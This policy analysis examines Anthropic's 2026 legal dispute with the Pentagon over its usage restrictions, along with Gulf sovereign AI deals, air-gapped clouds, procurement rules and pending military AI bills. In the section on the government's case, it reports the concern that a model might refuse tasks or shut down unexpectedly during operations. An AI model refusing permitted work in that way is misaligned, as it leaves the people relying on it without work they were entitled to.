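Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the D.C. Circuit majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when the words Congress used indicate that Congress had other threats in mind. The trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors with less certainty.

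#### After the rulings

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

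Until that changes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them, while civilian agencies can buy it and contractors can use it elsewhere. Some contractors may drop it everywhere anyway. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. For a company that could easily use another model, this may be less work than proving which of its projects used Claude. Anthropic could then lose business that the law allows it to keep.

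### The government's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that it can't plan operations around an AI system that might stop working. A commander might use one to sort intercepted messages during a battle, and some of the messages might turn out to come from Americans. Whether this is mass surveillance depends on the meaning of a contract term, which the Pentagon's lawyers and the developer's may read differently. Even if the developer can't switch off the model, an integrator might suspend its service for fear of breaching the contract, or the model might refuse the task. Katsas described the danger as "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to a Reuters report in Defense News.

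Testing reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because nobody can rehearse every situation in a war. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company for permission, but that may not help either. An officer defending a ship against a swarm of drones might have seconds to decide, and the ban on autonomous weapons would matter most in such a case. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the Pentagon must be able to demand more from a supplier on which missions depend.

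Another question is who should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but neither can replace Anthropic's chief executive. People who like Anthropic's two red lines might object to those of another supplier, which could forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally, or in any war that its owners opposed. A military that accepted every vendor's limits would have to fight under differing private rules that did not bind its enemies.

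Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He held that a company may decide what it sells and the Pentagon may decline to buy it. A clearly worded restriction agreed in advance also gives a commander more certainty than one the supplier introduces during a crisis.

The reliability argument is therefore a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. It can also justify keeping Claude out of subcontractors' military products, since the model could otherwise reach the Pentagon through another company's software. It doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor should end unrelated commercial dealings with Anthropic. The argument about elected officials also applies to Congress, which had set conditions on the secretary's power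 to exclude suppliers and had never authorised the wider ban. Voters are also a weak check on secret surveillance, because they may not know it is happening.

The Pentagon kept using Claude for months after declaring it a risk. This could mean that officials did not expect it to fail, but a phase-out does not prove bad faith, because abruptly removing a working system during a conflict is also dangerous.

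### What the Pentagon's reliance on Claude was worth

The Pentagon relied on Claude for classified work, so it was locked in to Anthropic, at least for a while. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. In September, officials expected to finish moving classified work to other models by October, about seven months after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

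A customer that needs seven months to leave has reason to accept some limits in the meantime only if the supplier can credibly threaten to stop service. Anthropic had no technical means of switching off a deployed model, and Amodei had already promised to help with a transition. Trump also threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. The Pentagon could therefore keep using Claude while it prepared to replace it. Its dependence on Claude slowed Anthropic's exit but did not get the company a better contract.

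Amodei might have bargained harder by threatening to withdraw support at once. But this would have confirmed the Pentagon's stated fear, might have put soldiers in danger, and would have strengthened the case for forcing Anthropic to comply. A supplier that takes such harms seriously will find it hard to exploit a military customer's lock-in, especially in wartime.

The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic may at least have kept it talking. Michael was still exchanging drafts five days after the deadline, and Lin thought it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing Anthropic.

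#### Demand for Mythos

Anthropic gained more leverage from its next model, Mythos. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials at several agencies and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model. News outlets reported around then that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies' use of Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

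A government will evidently deal with a company it has blacklisted if that company offers something others cannot match. But officials could seek Mythos without accepting Anthropic's red lines, because finding weaknesses in software involves neither mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons. Anthropic also provided the help free to national security customers, which made the agencies' decision easier.

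In June the government showed that it had other means of pressure. It ordered Anthropic to cut off its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, including some of the company's own employees. Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* recounts that Anthropic said it could comply in time only by disabling the models for everyone. The order concerned foreigners' access, not military contracts, but a developer negotiating with the Pentagon is still dealing with a government that can interrupt its sales worldwide, whatever else the developer supplies.

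### Would a cloud business have changed the outcome?

Anthropic's refusal fits the claim that a developer can keep its red lines more easily when it has no infrastructure business at stake. But OpenAI had no such business at stake either, and it agreed to allow any lawful use on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The two companies probably differed in how much they valued the restrictions (B in the inequality). Anthropic told the court that removing them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Few suppliers would say that about a contract term, so other developers may give in to a much smaller penalty.

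If Anthropic had also run the Pentagon's cloud, it would have had far more to lose by refusing, but Hegseth would have found it much harder to ban the company. He could name several replacements for Claude in February, whereas removing a major cloud supplier would have meant moving stored data, software and years of work across the department. He might then have accepted the restrictions, or threatened to compel the company rather than exclude it. The Pentagon never faced that choice because every JWCC supplier with a model to sell accepted its terms.

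## Do sovereign AI deals make developers dependent on the governments they supply?

In a sovereign AI deal, the government can be the developer's investor and landlord as well as its customer. That gives it more ways to punish a refusal than the Pentagon had with Anthropic. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's sales and its suppliers, but it was neither the company's investor nor its landlord. A government that signs a sovereign deal usually also relies on American chips and models that it can't replace at home, which gives the companies that supply them some leverage in return.

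Most of these deals combine four things. The country gets data centre capacity, built on local land and using local power. One side invests in the other, as when Abu Dhabi's funds buy shares in American AI developers or when Microsoft bought shares in an Abu Dhabi company. Ministries, and sometimes the whole population, get access to the supplier's models. Data stays in the country and, under the strictest terms, on machines that the supplier can't access.

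The state comes to depend on the supplier for chips, new models and staff to run the machines, while the developer can come to depend on the state for investment, electricity and buildings it can't move. This dependence on the state adds to M in the bargaining inequality, the business a supplier risks by enforcing a red line. M also includes future funding from an investor, because a developer that runs short of money may not be able to train its next model.

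### OpenAI and Stargate UAE

In 2025 OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build their own AI capability, in coordination with the US government. It aimed for ten partnerships in the first phase, and the first was with the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes two investments, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi and Emirati money for Stargate's data centres in the United States. It also says the Emirates would become the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that everyone in the country would get a paid ChatGPT Plus subscription, but OpenAI promised only access to ChatGPT.

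The Straits Times puts the cost of the cluster at $30 billion. The cluster's first 200 megawatts, in two buildings, were complete by 8 December 2026, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). That is a fifth of the cluster and 4 per cent of the planned five-gigawatt campus. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March, and Iran later named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Officials now expect to spread the rest of the campus across the country.

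OpenAI has several ties to the same small group of people. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, the company that leads the project. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a G42 subsidiary, Inception42, signed a five-year agreement in November 2026 to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools. Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor, will use OpenAI's technology to analyse investments. According to Lee, funds from the region were reportedly discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

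Suppose an Emirati security agency wanted to use OpenAI's models to profile critics of the government, and OpenAI refused. The national security adviser might well care about the profiling, and he also controls the company that builds OpenAI's data centre and the one that distributes its models. The same people could control both cloud purchasing and AI policy in Abu Dhabi, whereas separate offices may handle them in Washington. So q, the chance that OpenAI would lose its other business by refusing, is probably higher in Abu Dhabi.

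A quarrel with the Emirates could also interrupt service for OpenAI's users in other countries, such as India, if OpenAI came to serve them from Abu Dhabi. OpenAI says the cluster there could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. Electricity is another source of dependence. According to Zanon, the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. A developer that needs that much power can't quickly find it elsewhere.

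Still, OpenAI could probably survive losing the cluster. The cluster's $30 billion cost is 6 per cent of the $500 billion that Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, gives for OpenAI's American project. But a state-owned Emirati investment group also backs that project, so OpenAI would still be using Emirati money if it moved the work to the United States.

#### What is public about the terms

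OpenAI's announcement contains no usage restrictions or suspension terms, and the company has published no contract with the Emirates. Its ordinary usage policy presumably applies unless a contract changes it. According to EnterpriseAM, which cites a press release, G42 will build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. If so, OpenAI may be able to see and stop prohibited uses, which Anthropic could not do on the Pentagon's classified networks. How much OpenAI can see will depend on what its staff may read and send abroad under Emirati rules.

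Abu Dhabi officials are already using OpenAI's models to check permit applications against the rules, starting with food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. The models run on chips inside the country, through what Stanciuc calls OpenAI's local inference service. This use is well within OpenAI's red line against high-stakes automated decisions, but the same method would work for residence permits. An official with 300 applications to clear in a day might approve whatever the model recommends, and no public document shows whether OpenAI could object.

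Even less is known about military use. Two people briefed on the redesign said officials were considering building inside mountains to protect the most sensitive data, such as the military's, according to a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. Neither side has said whether OpenAI's models will process that data, or under what rules.

### Microsoft's investment in G42

In its deal with Abu Dhabi, Microsoft is the investor. It plans to spend $15.2 billion in the Emirates between 2023 and 2029, which it says is "not money raised in the UAE". The total includes $1.5 billion for a stake in G42 and more than $10 billion in capital spending, largely on data centres. Abu Dhabi therefore can't put pressure on Microsoft by withholding investment.

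The UAE has other ways to put pressure on Microsoft, because the company can't move its data centres out of the country. Microsoft's bargaining position was strongest before it built them. Cutting off G42 would also reduce the value of Microsoft's shares in that company. But spending of about $2.2 billion a year is modest for a firm of Microsoft's size, and it could afford to lose this business far more easily than a start-up could.

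When Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed what they call an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the parties are the companies themselves, which drafted it in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft (2024) described it as the first binding agreement of its kind. It commits both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers' identity.

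Most of these subjects concern theft and smuggling. A check on a customer's identity can expose a front company for a Chinese laboratory, but a national police force would pass it and could then use the model for mass surveillance. The section on responsible AI is the most likely place for a limit on such uses. Microsoft's announcements don't include that section's wording or specify whether Microsoft may suspend service for a breach.

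Microsoft describes the data centres as its own, so it should be able to switch off a service there, as it did for Unit 8200. It also uses them to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The Emirates would find it hard to do without American suppliers, but they could replace any single developer by choosing another model in Microsoft's catalogue. A ministry in a dispute with OpenAI over Stargate might still be able to use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, on terms that Microsoft had negotiated.

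### Anthropic's debate over Gulf money

Anthropic wanted Gulf investment without the other parts of a bundled deal. It turned down Saudi investment in 2024, citing national security, although an Emirati firm later bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX. In July 2025, WIRED obtained an internal message in which Dario Amodei told employees that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he acknowledged that this would "enrich dictators" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it".

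His reason was competition. He estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East, and thought it would be substantially harder to stay among the leading developers without it. He wanted the investments to be "purely financial" and narrow in scope, so that investors would gain no leverage over the company.

Amodei also explained how that plan could fail. An investor who might join future rounds has "some soft power" even if nobody promises anything, he wrote, because the company will hesitate to offend it. He worried that Anthropic might have to agree to other things to get the largest sums. He blamed a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained an advantage by getting closer to Gulf governments, and said that without a common position across the industry, Anthropic had to deal with the problem alone.

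Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that Anthropic had named Qatar's sovereign fund a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round in September 2025. The fund then joined rounds of $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May, according to Zawya. The Intercept (2026) reported that MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi's royal family controls, also invested in Anthropic twice that year.

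So far these investors probably have little power over Anthropic. The May round valued the company at $965 billion, so even a $5 billion investment would have bought only about 0.5% of it. Neither Gulf fund helped lead the round. The valuation had risen fivefold since September, which suggests that investors were competing to get in. A threat to stay out of the next round carries little weight when others would take the place, but it would carry more if the valuation fell and other investors lost interest. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public also gives it another source of money.

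There is no public report of a Gulf investor asking Anthropic to relax a restriction. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand in the same month that it took money from both funds, but Qatar and the Emirates had no obvious stake in that dispute. A better test would be a request from one of these governments to use Claude in a way Anthropic forbids, and if there has been one, neither side has disclosed it.

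OpenAI has taken on more risk than Anthropic. If Anthropic offended Abu Dhabi, it would risk future investment and whatever sales it makes there through companies such as Microsoft. OpenAI would also risk a data centre, a distribution agreement and money for its American sites. By insisting on purely financial investment, Amodei was in effect trying to unbundle the deal. This limits what a government can threaten, but the soft power he described would remain.

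### Can the supplier's home government protect a red line?

The Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China in return for Nvidia's chips and other advanced American products, according to The Straits Times. That removed the most obvious alternative to American suppliers and left the Emirates dependent on US export licences.

A licence condition could protect a red line better than a developer's usage policy can. Suppose the US government licensed 50,000 chips on condition that nobody used them for mass surveillance and that American auditors could inspect the logs. If an Emirati ministry asked the operator to ignore the condition, the operator could reply that both of them would lose the chips. Competition did much to defeat Anthropic's restrictions at the Pentagon, but it wouldn't help the ministry if every licence carried the same condition, because no other American company could offer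 looser terms.

The leverage would last as long as the country wanted more chips. Under the Biden administration, licences let Microsoft build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the Emirates. The Trump administration approved another 60,400 in September 2025, under what Microsoft calls updated and stringent safeguards. The US government could therefore set new conditions before most of the chips arrived.

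No public document shows that Washington has used this power to limit what Emirati agencies do with a model. Microsoft describes the conditions only as cybersecurity, national security and other technology requirements. The Emirates' promise to cut ties with China suggests that Washington's main concern is where the chips and models might end up. Washington also seems unlikely to defend developers' red lines abroad, since the Pentagon has spent 2026 removing them from its own contracts.

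The US government can also cut off foreign users quickly, as it showed in June when its order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Fortune (2026) described the episode as a warning to investors that the government was willing to shut down a company's main product overnight. A foreign ministry that relied on Claude could likewise have concluded that it might lose a model without breaking any rule, through a decision that neither it nor the developer had a say in.

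### Clouds that the supplier cannot switch off

A government can protect itself by running the supplier's technology on machines that the supplier can't reach. In November 2025, Google Cloud announced a multimillion-dollar contract to provide NATO's communications agency with an air-gapped version of its cloud, including AI tools, for the alliance's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (Google Cloud, 2025). Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato* reports that Google had signed a similar deal with the UK's defence ministry several months earlier.

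Neither contract is likely to make Google financially dependent on its customer. Contracts of this size are very small compared with its cloud revenue, so losing either over a red line would cost it little, and there is no sign that NATO or the British government invests in the company in return. Google would instead have difficulty finding out that someone had crossed the line and responding to it.

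Infrastructure Brief reports that NATO keeps operational control. The parties did not disclose the terms of the NATO contract, so it is not public which uses Google forbids, if any, or whether Google may suspend its service. The British deal's terms on these points are not public either.

Even a clear right to suspend would have limited effect on a system that the customer runs. If a newspaper revealed a forbidden use of a Google model on such a system, Google could withhold updates, technical support and its next model, but the old model would keep working. It would fall behind within a year or two, which would matter to a unit that wanted the best available help with cyber operations but might not matter to one that only needed to sort intercepted messages.

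An isolated network operated by the customer restricts suppliers more than the no-suspension clause in Israel's Nimbus contract does. Under that clause, Google and Amazon could still stop a service if they were willing to break the contract and pay the penalty. On an isolated network, they would have no technical means to stop it.

Isolating a cloud doesn't always give the customer control of it, however. In June 2026 NATO (2026) invited bids for a prototype cloud to hold data classified up to NATO SECRET and support "AI-enabled decision-making", among other purposes. One of the two designs it asked for is a fully isolated cloud outside NATO's own premises. If the supplier's employees run the site, they could still shut the system down by hand, although they might not be able to see what its users are doing. A developer whose model runs on another company's isolated cloud could neither shut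 the system down nor see how it is used.

Hospitals, like armies, have good reasons to want this protection, because they can't plan around a model that may disappear when its developer quarrels with its own government. But a system that keeps running through an arbitrary order from Washington will also keep running when the developer has proof that the buyer is using it for mass surveillance. Local machines don't guarantee continuity, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months after the Iranian strikes on its data centres.

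A government can go further and use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that these suit a state best because no vendor can withdraw them. A government that holds the model can also train away its refusals and ignore its licence, so the developer would have no practical way to enforce a ban on a particular use.

Grogan also claims that open models now match commercial ones for most tasks, but the best closed models are still some months ahead, and a government that wants them has to deal with the companies that own them. Grogan notes that the leading open reasoning models in early 2026 came mostly from China. The Emirates promised to cut their AI ties with China to get American chips, so adopting a Chinese model could put their supply of those chips at risk.

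## Which changes to procurement would make restrictions hold?

Governments usually deal with lock-in by making suppliers easier to replace, which can make a developer's red line harder to keep. A government that can change supplier in a month has little reason to accept a limit it dislikes. Better contracts would help a developer more, but only if the government agrees to them. A statute would bind the government no matter which company it buys from. In 2026 senators wrote limits on military AI into the annual defence bill, but Congress had not passed it by 3 December.

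### Rules against lock-in

The European Union has gone furthest in making it easier to leave a cloud provider. Its Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, lets customers leave on no more than two months' notice and requires the provider to help them move. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for the move. The Act does not affect member states' powers over defence and national security, so it should help a health ministry more than an army. Developers that rent computing power are also cloud customers, so a European developer whose provider pressed it to drop a restriction could leave more cheaply, provided it could find enough chips elsewhere.

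The White House issued guidelines on buying AI in April 2025. They encourage agencies to avoid vendor lock-in and to prevent government data from being used to train commercial models, according to a press release from Senator Eric Schmitt on Capitol Releases. The guidelines don't cover national security systems, the area of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Schmitt, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, have proposed similar rules for the Pentagon in the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act. They first introduced it in December 2024 and reintroduced it on 15 May 2025, when the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In a summary of the bill, Warren's office (2025) cites JWCC and argues that the Pentagon must avoid terms that make switching difficult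 or expensive.

The U.S. Senate's *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025), a bill, would require the Pentagon to hold a competition for each purchase of cloud computing, data infrastructure or a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). The Pentagon would have to favour technology that works across several clouds, unless doing so was infeasible or would substantially endanger national security. It would also have to report to Congress every year on market power in AI.

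The competition rule might help an independent developer, because the Pentagon could no longer simply take a model from its cloud supplier's catalogue. The developer could then bid directly and propose its own terms. But the bill doesn't address usage policies. Its auditing provisions serve the government rather than the developer, and it gives suppliers no right to block a particular use.

Neither the European nor the American measures put a restriction into a contract, show the developer how officials use its model or let it intervene. They mainly affect whether a developer can afford to refuse, and they can make refusing harder. Cheaper switching saves taxpayers money, but it also gives the government less reason to accept a restriction.

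### When do several suppliers help?

When the Pentagon announced its classified AI agreements in May 2026, it promised to prevent "AI vendor lock". In the same press release, quoted by PYMNTS, it called for American developers "that enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" in military missions. The Pentagon apparently wanted a choice of suppliers, but only among companies that would allow every lawful use.

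Suppose each supplier has an 80 per cent chance of refusing a particular use, independently of the others. If the Pentagon has only one supplier, it has an 80 per cent chance of being unable to buy that use. If it has seven, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. For an even chance that all seven refuse, each would have to be about 91 per cent likely to do so. In practice the decisions aren't independent, because once one company agrees to sell, the others can no longer prevent the use and have less reason to lose money by refusing.

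Having several suppliers helps keep a red line in place when all of them hold it. The government can then switch suppliers over price or reliability, but switching won't get it the forbidden use. Developers would struggle to coordinate this because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors about whom to refuse. They can object separately to a published draft, as they did when GSA proposed its civilian clause. They could also each publish the same restriction, but any of them could later withdraw it, as Google did in 2025.

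Having rivals can also protect a developer from compulsion. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready if Anthropic told them to stop using it. A government with six other suppliers has less need to do that. The developer can leave without giving up its red line, but another company's model may then do the work.

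*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes that armed forces buying AI test whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. This is sensible planning for a military, and passing the test would reduce the fear of a sudden shutdown that drove much of the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Passing would also leave the supplier with almost no leverage over how the military used AI.

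### What could a better contract do?

#### Separate the model from the infrastructure

If a government buys a model and a cloud under separate agreements, a dispute over the model does not have to endanger the cloud business. In the earlier example, a developer gave up a red line worth 100 because a 30 per cent chance of losing its infrastructure business raised the expected cost of enforcing the line to 130. If separate contracts cut that chance to 10 per cent, the expected cost falls to 70 and the developer enforces the line.

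Signing two separate agreements won't achieve this if the same officials manage both and can use either to punish a refusal. The agreements would need different renewal dates and a promise that a dispute over one won't be grounds for ending the other. In the United States, the termination rule in President Trump's June memorandum is an obstacle to such a promise.

Separation also does little for a developer that sells only models, since it has no infrastructure business to protect. It could still benefit indirectly if the cloud company that hosts its model no longer feared losing its own contracts.

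#### Make the restriction reach the user

A flow-down clause should cover every contract in the chain, including the one the government signs, and give the developer the right to enforce its restriction directly.

A short side agreement might be simpler. The agency would promise the developer that it will observe the restriction whether it obtains the model from the developer, a cloud catalogue or an integrator. This would have removed the doubt over whether the Pentagon itself, or only Anthropic's partners, had accepted Anthropic's limits. It would also stop an agency from getting around a restriction by buying the same model through another company. But a side agreement improves only the contract text, and an agency that insists on being allowed any lawful use will refuse to sign.

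#### Suspend one use and keep the rest running

A right to terminate is a clumsy way to enforce a red line because, as Tillipman points out, using it means withdrawing the technology entirely. A developer will hesitate to do that over one office's conduct, and a military customer has good reason to fear it. Microsoft's response to Unit 8200 was narrower and left most of the ministry's services running.

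A contract could provide for this kind of response in advance. Suppose an intelligence office uses a model to profile people who attended a demonstration. The developer, or someone acting for it, would send a notice identifying the relevant clause, and the office would have a few days to explain itself. If the explanation was inadequate, the agency's own administrators would cut off that office's access to the model. Other offices would keep their access, and the contract could exempt any system in use in combat until the operation ended.

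Having the agency shut off access itself might also satisfy the June memorandum, which forbids arrangements that let a company disable a system. JWCC already lets the government turn a service off for a chosen group of users. But an agency determined to continue could ignore the notice. The developer could then take the documented breach to a court or a congressional committee, and it could withhold its next model.

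The combat exemption would protect soldiers from a sudden loss of service, but it would make the clause much less useful against autonomous weapons, since a forbidden strike would be over before anyone could act. The red line on those weapons depends more on checks before deployment. A contract could, for example, forbid connecting the model to a weapon's firing controls until both sides had approved the design.

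#### Add an auditor with a security clearance

None of these clauses can work on a classified network until someone discovers the breach. The Pentagon won't send its logs to a developer, but it might let an independent auditor with a clearance read them on site and tell the developer only whether a use broke the contract, without describing the operation.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* recommends that the state log prompts, the model version, the rules triggered and any human intervention. The logs are meant to help the state investigate errors and return to an earlier version, but an auditor could also use them to look for forbidden uses.

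Random checks of prompts would catch routine abuse more easily than rare abuse. If one prompt in 1,000 served a forbidden purpose and the auditor could recognise it, reading 3,000 random prompts would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If the rate were one in a million, the auditor would have to read about 3 million for the same chance. By May, users of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal had entered tens of millions of prompts in five months, according to PYMNTS. A forbidden use could therefore make up a tiny share of prompts and still happen often enough to matter, so the auditor would also need to search for particular patterns and interview staff.

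The auditor's independence could be a bigger problem than the sampling. The government grants security clearances and can revoke them, while an auditor chosen and paid by the developer would look like the developer's agent. It would help if the government and the developer jointly appointed the auditor for a fixed term, and if the auditor had to send findings to the congressional committees that oversee the armed forces. But auditors can only apply the contract, so if it permits any lawful use, they may find nothing to report.

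#### Who could obtain these terms?

These terms would cover the first three conditions fairly well, but a developer needs bargaining power to get them. OpenAI had some in the days after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, but by May the Pentagon had several suppliers for its classified networks. The next opportunities should come in 2027, when the two-year AI agreements end and the Pentagon makes the first awards under JWCC's successor. A developer with a much better model than its rivals might get an auditor and a narrow right of suspension, but others probably won't.

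### Limits that bind the government, whoever supplies it

A statute avoids this bargaining problem. If Congress bans a use, "any lawful use" no longer includes it, and a permissive competitor can't legally offer it. A developer that had accepted the broad term would also have a reason to object, because the banned use would fall outside its contract.

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that this phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

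Members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI in 2026. The table draws mainly on Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) for the Senate bills and on Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) for the House bill.

| Bill and sponsors | Main rules | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bans AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, AI monitoring of people in the United States, and lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment | The defence secretary may waive the weapons ban in "extraordinary circumstances" |
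| HALO Act (Schiff) | A named commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements; operators must be able to shut systems down | Bans mass surveillance only in some cases |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Senior approval and notice to Congress for the riskiest uses | The Pentagon may delay notice for national security reasons |
| RAIDA Act (Coons and Reed) | Testing, certification and human control of autonomous weapons | Exempts some supervised systems that the secretary considers safer, unless Congress objects |
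| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Design, testing and training that keep operators in control; records of targeting decisions | Relies on design and testing more than on bans |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs) | Human oversight of lethal AI weapons; for five years, commanders must check AI-generated targets against a source that isn't AI | Exempts missile defence |

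The HALO Act would also protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo. This protection could matter as much as the formal reports, because outsiders learned about Unit 8200's archive from people who knew of it.

#### Where the bills stand

The most likely route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress passes every year. In early June, NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reported that Senator Elissa Slotkin expected her proposal to be included in the Senate's base text, which she took as a sign of support from both parties. The Armed Services Committee approved its draft on 10 June. The draft drew largely on the Coons and Reed bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

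Just Security found that the Senate draft contains all three of Slotkin's bans and drops her waiver. The weaker House version requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and cover subjects such as human responsibility, testing and auditing, but lets it decide most of the content.

The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, eight days after a Senate vote to move towards debate failed (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said the NDAA was ready to pass if it could be combined with other legislation (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026). Thune was preparing a package that would also keep the government open after 11 December. The negotiators had not yet released its text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether the Senate's AI limits had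 survived.

#### Would the statute match the red lines?

The Senate draft is looser on weapons than Anthropic's red line. It defines human responsibility partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". An officer who watches 30 drones choose and attack their own targets, and who can call them off, might meet that definition without approving any strike. The House bill has a similar gap, since it would accept human oversight, human approval or a human in the loop. The Senate draft also endorses wider use of autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

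The surveillance limits are harder to assess. The Arms Control Association considers the Senate draft less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Modern Action says Slotkin's own bill would bar the military from using AI to target people in the United States "without a clear legal reason". A final law with a similar exception may not stop an agency from profiling people with legally purchased data, the practice Amodei objected to.

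The Pentagon says it has no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or for weapons that operate without human involvement, according to a report on Newswav. If so, a statute would prohibit little that it wants to do. But Amodei and the Pentagon disagree about what the law already forbids, and a statute would settle that only if it defined surveillance to include the analysis of purchased data. These bills also apply only to the Defense Department, so they would not stop a police force or an immigration agency from using the same model, and they would not restrict Israel or the Emirates.

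Enforcement would remain difficult even if Congress acted. The Senate draft would require records of how systems select targets and a central repository of failures and near misses, so officials would have evidence to examine. But it would assign much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. People under secret surveillance rarely know enough to sue, and neither the draft nor the other bills would give developers access to the records. An auditor with security clearance would therefore still be useful.

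### Should companies set such limits at all?

Hegseth said in January that the Pentagon would judge AI models by whether they were accurate, relevant to the mission and free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". Such resentment of technology companies predates the dispute with Anthropic. About a decade ago, Apple refused the FBI's request to unlock a gunman's iPhone. Christian Brose, a former Senate official who now works for the weapons maker Anduril, wrote that Washington took the refusal as evidence that Silicon Valley was "morally unserious". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* recounts the episode.

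The strongest argument against company limits is that officers remain responsible for choices the supplier has narrowed by deciding which options its software will offer. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* argues that, for this reason, a human can approve every action and still lack real authority.

Sellers can reply that their restrictions describe what their product can safely do. A company that makes a crane for ten-tonne loads may decline to sell it for lifting fifteen. AI can also fail in conditions its buyers didn't expect. Just Security reports that in early tests of Maven, the system identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and 30 per cent in snow. Those tests involved image recognition, so they are weak evidence about today's language models, but they show why a developer might refuse to let its product control a weapon.

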